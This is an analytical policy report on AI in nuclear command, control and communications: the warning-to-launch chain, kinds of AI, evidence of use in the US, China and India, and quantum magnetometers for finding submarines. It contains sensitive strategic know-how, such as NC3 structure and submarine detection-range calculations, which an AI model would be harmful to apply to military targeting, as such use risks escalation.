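# AI in nuclear command and military decision-making: the case for common understandings before standards and controls

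## How nuclear command works, and what kinds of AI are in question

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry or withhold orders to use nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their NC3 systems differ widely in size, age and organisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, includes an estimate that the American system has about 250 component systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

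Nuclear-armed states are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into these systems and into the conventional military networks that share equipment with them. Quantum sensors, clocks and communications may change the same systems later. Governments and researchers disagree about whether to settle what the terms mean and how the technology behaves first, or to restrict its use at once. The answer depends largely on where in the chain a computer's output matters and which of several quite different technologies "AI" refers to.

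### From a sensor to a launch order

The American chain is the best documented in public, although large parts of it remain secret. If a missile is launched from a silo on another continent, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its engine, and a ground radar later detects the missile itself. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a 2020 US Department of Defense handbook, divides the work into four steps. Sensor sites report what they have detected (surveillance). Analysts combine the reports with one another and with intelligence (correlation). Operators check the automated displays by talking directly to the sensor sites about whether the reports are valid (warning). Finally, someone must judge how likely it is that an attack is in progress (assessment). For North America, one officer makes that judgement, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense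 Command (NORAD), who must weigh the sensor data rather than just pass them on.

The safeguard against a faulty sensor is a second sensor that relies on a different physical principle, a practice specialists call dual phenomenology. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts how a Soviet warning system in 1983 registered sunlight passing through clouds as five American missiles. A radar would have had nothing to track. Published accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that an American alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says more loosely that two sources "help clarify the operational situation". In either case, the protection works only if no single fault can corrupt both streams of data, and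 a program that merges them before anyone looks at them could introduce such a fault.

After the assessment, the defense secretary and the most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, join an emergency conference call with the president. They describe the possible attack and the available responses. The president then decides alone, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. Doubts about an order's legality may lead to consultation and changes, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president can choose a prepared war plan from the "football", a satchel that a military aide always keeps close by. If time allows, the president can instead ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, for an alternative.

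In the next step, authentication, the president gives officers at the Pentagon personal codes, reportedly from a card that insiders call the "biscuit". The codes establish who is speaking but do not test whether the warning was true, so this step does not catch errors that earlier steps missed.

STRATCOM then carries out the order by sending encrypted messages to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world broadcast continuously to submerged submarines. E-6B aircraft can relay orders if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. The network also has to carry an order to stop. At the weapon, two people must act together.

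### The always/never requirement

Everything in this chain has to meet two requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president has authorised it, and never in any other circumstances.

Measures that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons tend to make authorised use less reliable, and the reverse is also true. Permissive action links, which U.S. Air Force doctrine lists among its safety measures, prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code. They stop a rogue crew, but they would also stop a loyal crew that never received the code. If a leader hands launch authority to field commanders in advance, retaliation no longer depends on the capital, but more people are in a position to start a nuclear war.

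Warhead engineers treat reliability and safety as separate problems. Reliability is the probability that the weapon works as its designers intended. Safety concerns how it fails. For example, a warhead in a burning aircraft must stay inert even if nobody intervenes. Designers therefore put a switch in the firing circuit that responds only to one complex pattern of electrical pulses. The weapon does not store that pattern, and a person has to enter it.

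A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). With one sensor and one alarm threshold, engineers can reduce either error only by accepting more of the other. Distinguishing missiles from everything else more accurately would reduce both, which is a large part of AI's appeal in early warning. False negatives are harder to measure than false positives, which turn up in daily service. No state has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to estimate false negatives from test launches and simulations.

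### Launching on warning, or waiting

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons explode. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. US policy allows both. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the US keeps weapons ready to launch within minutes, but no rule requires the president to launch them that quickly. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack.

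A state that launches on warning fires before the incoming missiles land, so it has to detect the launch, assess the warning, confer, decide and transmit the order within the missiles' flight time. That is roughly thirty minutes from Russia to the continental United States and less from a submarine offshore. Under this policy, a false alarm that passed every check could start a war by itself. A state can instead wait until explosions confirm the attack, but by then they will have killed people on a vast scale. Waiting also requires weapons and a command system that survive the strike: submarines at sea, bombers already in the air, and a leader or successor who can still reach them.

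Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, argued for removing the president's options of first use and launch on warning, and for building a command system robust enough to make retaliation after an attack dependable. Dumbacher reports an intermediate proposal, "decide under attack", in which the president decides to retaliate while the missiles are in flight but orders the military to hold fire until a later time. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

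Defenders of the present arrangement, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, reply that a president can already wait for better information, that leaders would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that being able either to wait or to launch quickly strengthens deterrence. They are right that the president is free to wait, but they leave out what keeping the quick option requires even when nobody uses it. Sensors, conferences and procedures all have to be fast enough for the worst case, and this need for speed is one of the main reasons for automating them.

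A state that keeps its forces off alert meets the always/never requirement differently. If it stores warheads apart from missiles, a false alarm cannot lead to a launch within minutes. "Always" becomes the harder half, because crews have to join warheads to missiles under threat of attack and leaders have to live long enough to give the order. How a state lays out its command also matters. Saltini and colleagues note that India and Pakistan place their command hubs close to their political centres, which keeps control tight but raises concern about single points of failure. China, they write, has a much simpler system than the American and Russian networks from the Cold War and can add new technology to it faster.

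An error in warning software is most dangerous in states that keep missiles ready to launch, while lost communications do more harm in states that do not. This difference can shrink in a crisis, when a state that normally keeps its warheads in storage may remove them.

### Four things that go by the name of AI

How far anyone can check a program's output depends on whether it is traceable, meaning a person can follow the steps from input to result, and repeatable, meaning the same input gives the same result again. Investigators need to trace those steps to find out why a false alarm occurred, and testers need repeatable results to know that the system will behave in service as it did in the test.

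The oldest kind of AI in this field follows fixed rules that programmers write, such as raising an alert if the heat exceeds a certain level and the path fits a ballistic curve. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early warning relies on rule-based AI, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and sends the result to people for validation. Anyone with access to the program can see which rule it applied and can reproduce the result. The rule may still be wrong, since its programmers may not have foreseen the case. Mishra and Reiner also describe expert systems, programs that apply a store of specialist knowledge, as deterministic and yet as improving with experience. Both can be true only if someone freezes each version before use, because the same input may give a different answer once the stored knowledge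 changes.

Engineers build a trained classifier from many labelled examples instead of a written list of conditions. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given a satellite image, the finished classifier returns a category and a score, such as "mobile launcher, 0.93". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and Messmer warns that their decisions are hard to understand and that people cannot necessarily replicate them. Their output is repeatable in a narrow sense, because a classifier whose numbers stay fixed will normally give the same score for the same image. But a slightly different image, or a retrained version of the classifier, may produce a different score for no reason that anyone can state. Messmer adds that there have been few nuclear crises to supply training data, and that a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the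 signals in a new one.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A staff officer might use one to summarise intelligence reports or draft options. At each step the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment and usually picks at random among the likelier ones, so the same question can produce different answers. If operators switch off the random choice, the same question is much more likely to produce the same answer, though small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a word and therefore the text that follows.

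Tracing how a language model reached its output is harder than it looks. Many models write out intermediate steps before an answer, and Mishra and Reiner say that this "chain of thought" makes the process more transparent and verifiable. But the steps are themselves generated text, so they may read as a sound argument without being what led to the answer.

Agents are programs that act through software tools. An agent, today usually built around a language model, might search a database, run a calculation or send a message, then choose its next action based on the result. Developers can log every action, so they can trace what an agent did even when nobody can trace why. Agents' behavior is the hardest to reproduce because each action changes the conditions for the next. To rerun an episode, a tester has to restore the databases, the incoming messages and the timing as well as the model. When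 several agents pass work to one another, any variation in one affects the input to the rest.

Real products mix these technologies. An agent may use a classifier and then pass the result through a filter of fixed rules. If a government announces only that its command centre uses "AI", its rivals learn very little about whether anyone could check the output.

### An understanding, a standard and controls

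Smoke alarms illustrate the difference between common understandings, standards and controls. Suppose the owners of a block of flats are tired of sirens at night. They have to agree on what counts as a false alarm, and they may disagree about burnt toast, which makes smoke without a fire. If they settle that toast counts, they have a common understanding, and nobody has to replace a detector. If they then allow each detector one false alarm a year and agree on how to count them, they have a standard. A ban on detectors that exceed the limit would be a control.

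The owners do not have to follow that order. On the first evening, they could forbid any detector that turns on the sprinklers without a person's approval. They could do this without agreeing on a rate of false alarms or running a test, but they would have to agree on what counts as approval, including whether a caretaker who presses "confirm" every time without looking has given it.

For safety purposes, the U.S. Department of Defense defines a nuclear detonation as a release of nuclear energy greater than that from exploding four pounds of TNT. This definition lets it limit the chance of a premature detonation before a weapon receives its enabling signals to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Without the definition, two laboratories could test the same warhead and disagree about whether it had failed.

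Those are one state's rules for its own weapons. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), a report on a workshop of fifty specialists, found no common standards between states for how NC3 should perform. States would even need to agree on what counts as a "false alarm". Suppose a satellite reports a launch that never happened, and an operator dismisses the report after one call to the sensor site. A state that counts sensor reports would record a false alarm, while a state that counts only the warnings that reach its leaders would record none. Both could truthfully declare that they had stayed within the same maximum rate.

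## Where AI is entering nuclear and conventional command

To compare false alarms, states need to know which software was behind each one, and governments publish little about that. For the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) survey *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) drew heavily on contract records, technical journals and the trade press because official documents on AI in Chinese and Indian nuclear forces were so sparse. Many of these sources describe what AI could do in a weapon, which is weaker evidence than a description of what it does.

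A use of AI counts as confirmed if the people who run the system have described it as operating. It counts as announced if a government or company has declared a plan, an order or a trial, and as inferred if outsiders have reasoned that AI would suit the job.

### What the software does, function by function

| Function | What the software receives | What it produces | What an error could do | Public evidence |
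|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Inspection images, fault records, stocks of parts | Predicted failures, repair schedules | Ground a sound aircraft or leave a worn part in service | Confirmed in the US and India |
| Protecting networks | Traffic and access logs | Alerts, sometimes automatic blocking | Miss an intruder or block a genuine message | Analysts report it in US NC3; announced in China |
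| Processing sensor data | Infrared, radar and camera signals | Labelled detections with scores | Report a launch that did not happen or miss a real one | Fixed rules reported in missile warning; trained classifiers reported on Chinese satellites |
| Combining sources | Tracks and reports from several sensors | One picture of the situation | Turn one missile into several, or spread one sensor's fault | Chinese research; inferred for US missile warning |
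| Predicting an adversary's moves | Positions, past behaviour, intelligence reports | Forecasts and probabilities | Present an exercise as preparation for attack | Chinese research and trials; otherwise inferred |
| Proposing options | Goals, available forces, existing plans | A ranked list of actions | Leave out the safest course | Announced by US Strategic Command |
| Targeting | Imagery and target lists | Locations and priorities | Send a conventional strike against a nuclear unit | Confirmed for image recognition in conventional US forces; inferred for nuclear weapons |

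The evidence of AI use is firmest in maintenance. Saalman reports that the U.S. Air Force uses drones to survey the surfaces of B-52 bombers. In February 2025, the director of an Indian missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni missile. If software wrongly passes a panel on a bomber, a mechanic can still inspect it, but warheads are harder to check. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, has a strategy for using machine learning to compare inspection and test data with computer simulations. An error that made an ageing component look sound could affect every warhead of that design, and engineers cannot routinely detonate warheads to test them.

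AI used for network protection can affect both halves of the always/never requirement. A filter that misses an intruder weakens "never", while one that cuts off traffic it classes as suspicious could hold back a genuine order or a message cancelling one. The second risk depends largely on whether the software can block messages by itself or only raise an alert. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is making progress with AI. The Chinese military's Strategic Support Force reportedly gave the firm EverSec a contract in November 2020 for an AI platform to detect cyber threats.

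The accuracy figures often given for AI sensor processing are easy to misread. China's Jilin-1 observation satellite reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision after engineers added AI in 2022. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are correctly identified, and it falls when the target is rare. If a classifier spotted 95 per cent of mobile missile launchers and mistook one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a launcher, then in a region with 20 launchers and 100,000 other vehicles it would flag about 19 launchers and 100 other vehicles. Roughly five out of six alerts would be wrong.

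Software that combines data from several sensors must also identify which detections belong to the same object. If it treats two detections of one missile as two missiles, a single launch looks like the start of a salvo. By 2015, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, was working on deep learning and smart sensors to combine data from multiple radars.

AI predictions of a weapon's path are easier to test than predictions of a government's decisions. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Physics limits where such a vehicle can go, and engineers can compare the predicted path with a tracked flight. Forecasts of a rival government's next move have no comparable test, because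 so few nuclear crises have occurred. Chinese developers are still working on tools for military judgement. DataExa, a supplier to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has created the wargame simulator AlphaWar, and a team at the PLA's Information Engineering University reportedly runs AI simulations to assist commanders.

A decision-support system that proposes options can leave out an important one, and its users will struggle to notice. An officer can check whether a listed option is lawful and feasible, but has to think of any missing options unaided. In a nuclear crisis, the missing option may be to wait. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting, and a list that offers five kinds of strike but no option to delay already contains that bias.

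Accurate targeting software can still cause a disaster. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A program that correctly recognised the launcher in an image might not be able to identify the warhead, so a strike meant to protect American ships might destroy part of China's nuclear force. SIPRI lists conventional strikes that unintentionally compromise an adversary's nuclear deterrent as a possible cause of escalation.

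Governments disclose least about the functions closest to a launch decision, so states could be using AI in forecasting and nuclear targeting even though there is little evidence of it.

### The United States

The United States is exploring AI for nuclear command while it rebuilds its whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. Many parts of the system were built with analogue electronics, and engineers are only now converting them to digital. Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, that this work has received less attention than the new missiles, bombers and submarines. Digital equipment can be faster and more resilient, and it lets different systems exchange data more easily. It also exposes NC3 to risks of cyberattack and supply-chain tampering that the old equipment did not have, or had in a different form. Trained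 classifiers need digital data, so the conversion also makes wider use of AI possible.

Hays wants the modernised NC3 system to include AI, provided that the AI makes it more resilient and leaves people in meaningful control. Part of his worry is that the bureaucracy could put other goals ahead of nuclear safety. The commander of STRATCOM leads the NC3 enterprise, but several other organisations hold important responsibilities, and the new equipment must also fit in with larger conventional programmes. Hays notes that Congress addressed part of this danger in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that a message comes from the command authorities.

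General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). He said the command needed data scientists and saw opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He promised that a person would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision.

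Hays reads this testimony as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in NC3. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, draws the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Shanahan also quotes Cotton but omits the sentence about the nuclear systems architecture, which is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim. The rule-based AI that Mishra and Reiner describe in missile warning is also hard to reconcile with it, unless Shanahan means only newer kinds of AI.

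Since then, the evidence of direct use has grown a little. By June 2026, Scharre and Depp were writing about AI in NC3 cybersecurity. In *STRATCOM*, a trade-press report on the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Salem writes that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside modernising NC3. None of these statements indicates that a trained classifier or a language model is used to assess an attack or transmit a launch order.

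Saalman's survey shows that the rest of the American evidence is uneven. She reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential uses of AI in very-low-frequency receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's conference calls. The list shows interest in AI but does not establish that any has been installed. She found less evidence of AI in the missiles themselves, with no explicit mention of it on the submarine-launched Trident and a guidance system on the land-based Minuteman III that does not learn or adapt.

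Language models have a clearer place in the weapons laboratories. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models for research and nuclear weapons security, and that it would help install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced four pilot projects to speed up the use of generative AI in 15 areas, from command and control and decision support to software development. The pilots were for the military in general, but if they succeed, the officers who use the tools for conventional planning may also advise on a nuclear crisis.

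### China

Most of what outsiders know about China's NC3 comes from secondary sources. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government mentions building capabilities in early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but gives few details of how they work. Saalman can document the military's AI purchases better than its use of AI in nuclear command. Besides the EverSec order, she lists a PLA Ground Force contract with 4Paradigm, which advertises an automated machine-learning platform for decision-making. She also lists orders for satellite image analysis, data fusion and drone swarms.

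A single 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, is the source for many of these contracts, which date from 2020. China has since dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which placed several of them. The contracts are good evidence of what the PLA wanted at the time, but not of whether the products worked or which units now have them.

A Chinese satellite using AI reportedly tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022. In May 2024, details emerged of a radar satellite, Taijing-4 03, that had photographed the American naval base at Norfolk. Analysts believe it belongs to a group of five satellites with onboard processors that identify targets. Chinese military researchers have connected an experimental AI system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human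 opponents. The PLA also reportedly uses DeepSeek's models for non-combat support.

The evidence for AI in China's nuclear missiles is much weaker than Saalman's summary suggests. The summary lists precision guidance on the DF-26 among the AI functions that China "has integrated", but in the chapter she writes only that AI "has the potential to enhance" guidance and that pattern recognition "would" help the DF-26 hit moving ships. She is similarly tentative about the H-6N and H-20 bombers, and reports that China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in its discussions of AI. Her claims about the DF-26 and the bombers are inferences from what the weapons have to do. An inspector or negotiator who relied on the summary would credit China with systems that nobody has shown to exist.

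### India

Indian officials discuss military AI openly but almost never connect it with nuclear weapons. A July 2022 report by the Department of Defence Production covers uses from autonomous weapons to logistics but does not contain the word "nuclear". Most of the public debate comes from retired officers and academics. According to Saalman, Indian envoys to the United Nations have jointly refused to discuss the subject, although the interviews she cites took place in 2018.

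The best-documented uses are in production and in aircraft that can fly both conventional and nuclear missions. India's French-built Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, include a Thales processor that reportedly handles airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The processor speeds up reconnaissance but has no role in releasing weapons. Saalman also reports that the Indian navy is thought to be adding AI to the software that monitors propulsion, electricity and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels. A false reading could send a submarine back to port or keep it there, which would matter more to a small fleet than to a large one.

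### The other nuclear states

Yuan (2026) writes in general terms that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into NC3. Saalman observes that country-by-country accounts of how they are doing this remain limited.

Russia's Perimeter is a Soviet-era system meant to pass on a launch order if an attack has destroyed the leadership. It shows that a state can automate part of nuclear command without modern AI, but its existence is not evidence that Russia has added a trained model. In 2018, two Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, wrote that Russia and China both worried that American reconnaissance using AI could track mobile missile launchers. Russia might respond by automating more of its nuclear command system in the future.

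British and French policy statements are easier to find than descriptions of the two countries' software. In a 2022 paper to the United Nations, Britain, France and the United States said they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The Thales image processor brings AI to the Rafale, a type of aircraft that France exports to India and also flies in its own nuclear force. Any claim that French crews would use the processor on a nuclear mission is an inference.

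Outsiders have even less evidence about Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to confirm what software controls them. North Korea publishes almost nothing technical about its command system. In all three cases analysts would have to infer from conventional programmes, and a conventional drone or targeting tool shows little about nuclear command unless its data reach the people who control nuclear weapons.

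### How conventional systems reach a nuclear decision

In the United States, nuclear commanders receive data from sensors that conventional forces also use. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, prepared for his confirmation hearing in October 2025, STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the system that detects and assesses an attack. Space Command now runs the ground and space sensors, the missile warning centre and the software that fuses the sensor data. It also has to support conventional operations worldwide, so a change it makes for those operations can alter what nuclear commanders see.

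Correll wants to widen the range of sensors further, and told the committee that "non-traditional" sensors could make missile warning more accurate by adding real-time data from more sources. But if a trained classifier has already processed one of the added feeds, AI enters nuclear warning without anyone having decided to install it there. The officer in the warning centre may see only a labelled track, with no sign of how it got its label.

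Joint command programmes follow the same pattern. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation must align with it and with plans for a "hybrid" network of satellites. STRATCOM is also working with Space Command on requirements for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, and these include the nuclear warning and assessment function. Each connection can give nuclear commanders a faster and fuller picture, but it also adds a route by which faults in conventional software can reach them.

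China appears to separate nuclear from conventional command when sending launch orders, but not when analysing warning data. According to a report for the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, a nuclear order would most likely go from the Central Military Commission straight to the missile units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. But data from China's new radars and warning satellites reportedly go to joint theatre command posts for analysis. A rule that applied only to the path of the launch order would not cover AI in those posts.

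Intelligence is a slower route for AI into nuclear command. STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. That agency serves the whole military. Weeks before any missile warning, its reports can shape what nuclear commanders expect a rival to do.

Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 operations against Iran. Their statement does not show how accurate the tools were, which targets they influenced or how carefully anyone checked the results. Officers who have relied on a tool in one campaign will probably want it in the next. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a strike on a mislabelled building there could kill civilians but could not destroy part of a nuclear deterrent. In a war with China, where conventional and nuclear missiles can look alike, a strike based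 on the same kind of mistake could destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent.

Conventional military AI can also affect nuclear decisions, even with no connection to NC3, by making a rival fear for its second-strike capability. Chen and Zhu argue that AI can be destabilising just by weakening confidence that enough mobile launchers would survive, even if it cannot find them all. They fear that leaders would then feel pressure to strike first or would deploy unsafe AI systems of their own. Their report also gives reasons for calm: a state can harden its silos and deceive or attack the other side's sensors, and better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information about a rival's intentions.

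American planners have similar worries about their submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman summarises, suggests exploring road-mobile missiles in case AI and better sensors make submarines easier to find. Buying these missiles would be a nuclear response to conventional surveillance, which might not work as well as its owners hope.

### False confidence across the network

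Shanahan considers AI with launch authority the gravest danger, but also the easiest to understand and prohibit. He is more concerned that leaders will become too sure of information that AI has shaped at several earlier points, most of them outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of conventional networks feed, or could feed, into them.

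Such confidence can build up even when an analyst reasons properly. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival is preparing a nuclear strike at one in ten. Two reports then arrive, each five times as likely to appear if the preparations are real. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. If both rest on the same classifier's reading of the same image, the second adds no evidence, and the correct figure is about 36 per cent. Neither report mentions the classifier, so the analyst treats them as independent and arrives at 74 per cent.

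Shanahan describes several ways this could get worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt, grows stronger under time pressure. An adversary could exploit it with faked recordings of political leaders or false warning indicators. AI models that work acceptably alone may also behave unexpectedly when they receive each other's output. AI agents would act across networks with little supervision, and Shanahan thinks enforcing limits on them will be far harder than giving them tasks.

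Shanahan considers language models a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear command suggests. A staff officer might use one to summarise reports for a conventional assessment, and a nuclear planner might later rely on that assessment without knowing how it was written. In September 2025, he judged even the most advanced models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, which weakens that part of his case, but hidden use remains a problem, and people tend to check a tool less often once it is usually right.

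Intelligence services dealt with circular reporting long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the effects might not differ much from earlier ones. With human sources, though, an analyst can often ask where a claim came from, while a model's contribution may no longer be identifiable after a paragraph has passed through three offices. The wider network can also have only limited influence in the shortest crises, because an officer with minutes to judge a missile warning depends mainly on satellites and radars. Shanahan's mechanism is more plausible over days or weeks, when intelligence reports can persuade leaders that an attack is likely before an ambiguous signal arrives.

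Nobody has shown this happening in a real nuclear crisis, and Shanahan does not claim otherwise. He recommends precaution because he argues that no model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise under crisis conditions. Precaution is reasonable when a risk is rare and catastrophic, but it does little to help officials decide which of several hundred systems to examine first. He suggests mapping the possible influences of AI from the most likely to the most dangerous and giving the results to senior civilian and military leaders.

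In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is good evidence that American commanders are not rushing to automate nuclear decisions. It is much weaker evidence against Shanahan's view, because he expects AI to influence those decisions through planning and intelligence analysis. Giving nuclear AI a low priority could also leave fewer people to trace what conventional tools contribute to nuclear decisions.

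One of Shanahan's proposals is that American leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This could take effect without any agreement with a rival, but officials would first have to decide what counts as a contribution. An analyst might use a language model to draft a conclusion, translate an intercepted message, or only correct grammar. If the rule covered all three uses, nearly every document would carry a label and readers would soon ignore it, but if it covered only drafted conclusions, AI translation would go undisclosed even when an error changed the meaning of the message.

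## What quantum technologies could change

Quantum technologies may reach nuclear command the way AI does, inside equipment that a military bought for other reasons. Quantum devices control single atoms, electrons or photons (particles of light), or small clouds of them, and use physical effects that appear only at that scale. In the SIPRI primer *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, Krelina (2025) expects quantum sensors and clocks in particular to replace existing parts, with greater precision but no change in how they are operated. Some of these sensors and clocks are already in service, but no quantum computer can yet break today's encryption.

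### Finding a submarine by its magnetic field

Earth's magnetic field magnetises a submarine's steel hull, and the hull slightly distorts the field around it. Navies have used this distortion to hunt submarines since the Second World War. A common type of quantum magnetometer shines a laser through a vapour of atoms. A magnetic field shifts the atoms' energy levels, and the light shows by how much.

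In the MIT thesis *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) points out that the detector CAE makes for the US Navy's main submarine-hunting helicopter already works this way, using helium atoms, so newer quantum sensors would improve on an instrument that is already quantum. Krelina reports that in April 2025 China demonstrated a drone-mounted quantum magnetometer with a sensitivity measured in picotesla. A picotesla (pT) is a trillionth of a tesla, and Earth's magnetic field is about 50 million pT.

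From a distance, a submarine's magnetism resembles that of a small bar magnet, or dipole. To the side of the magnet, the strength of its field is

B = (μ₀ / 4π) × m / r³

where r is the distance in metres, m is the magnetic moment (the strength of the magnet, in A·m²) and μ₀ / 4π is a constant equal to 10⁻⁷. Off the ends of the magnet, the field is twice as strong. For an assumed moment of 100,000 A·m², the field is 80 pT at 500 metres and 10 pT at one kilometre. Doubling the range divides the signal by eight, so the detector has to pick out a field one-eighth as strong.

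The best sensors can measure far weaker fields than these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks*, give sensitivities down to tens of femtotesla (thousandths of a picotesla) for atomic-vapour magnetometers, but they put the background noise at sea at hundreds of picotesla. Waves, rocks, passing ships and solar activity all disturb the field, and a more sensitive instrument also records those disturbances more precisely. The useful range therefore depends on the weakest field an operator can distinguish from this noise.

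| Weakest field that stands out | Range for 100,000 A·m² | What has that level of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pT | 460 m | The sea, at the low end of the range Li and colleagues give |
| 10 pT | 1 km | An airborne detector after noise removal, in a test Coy cites |
| 1 pT | 2.2 km | The electronics and atoms of a current helium detector |
| 0.01 pT | 10 km | Roughly the best atomic sensors, with no outside noise |

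These ranges agree fairly well with published claims. CAE advertises a range of 1,200 metres for its detector, where the assumed submarine would produce a field of about 6 pT. Krelina, drawing on Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), gives about 10 kilometres as the theoretical limit for quantum magnetometers and several hundred metres for conventional ones. The 10-kilometre figure assumes that sensors reach their own sensitivity limits, which the noise of the sea prevents.

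The magnetic moment is the least certain number in the calculation. Coy computes 1.65 million A·m² along the hull of a Columbia-class submarine, the next American missile boat, which would make every range in the table about 2.5 times longer. The inputs in Coy's thesis do not support so high a figure. The moment induced by Earth's field is at most the product of the hull's susceptibility (how readily it magnetises), the field strength and the volume. With Coy's susceptibility of 0.5, a field of about 28 amperes per metre and a volume of about 20,000 cubic metres, the maximum is 280,000 A·m², which would lengthen the ranges by only 40 per cent. Navies can shrink the moment by demagnetising hulls more often, fitting electrical coils that cancel the field, or building with less magnetic metals, as the Soviet Union did with titanium.

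The range also has to cover the vertical distance to the submarine. If a drone flies 100 metres above the water and the submarine is 200 metres below the surface, a range of 460 metres lets the drone search only about 350 metres to either side. At a satellite 400 kilometres up, the submarine's magnetic field would be less than a millionth of a picotesla. Quantum gravimeters, which measure tiny changes in gravity, have almost no extra mass to detect, because a submerged submarine weighs about the same as the water it displaces.

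### What more sensors and better software would add

Navies could try to make up for short range with large numbers of sensors. Coy cites an estimate from Rand (2023), a University of Maryland dissertation, that making the oceans transparent would take about a million floating detectors, each with a range of 10 kilometres. Together they would cover about 314 million square kilometres, or most of the world's ocean. A state interested in one patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 32,000 detectors. With a range of one kilometre, it would need 3.2 million, because the area each detector covers falls with the square of its range. The state would also have to maintain the detectors through storms and sabotage, and a rival would notice so large a network long before it was complete.

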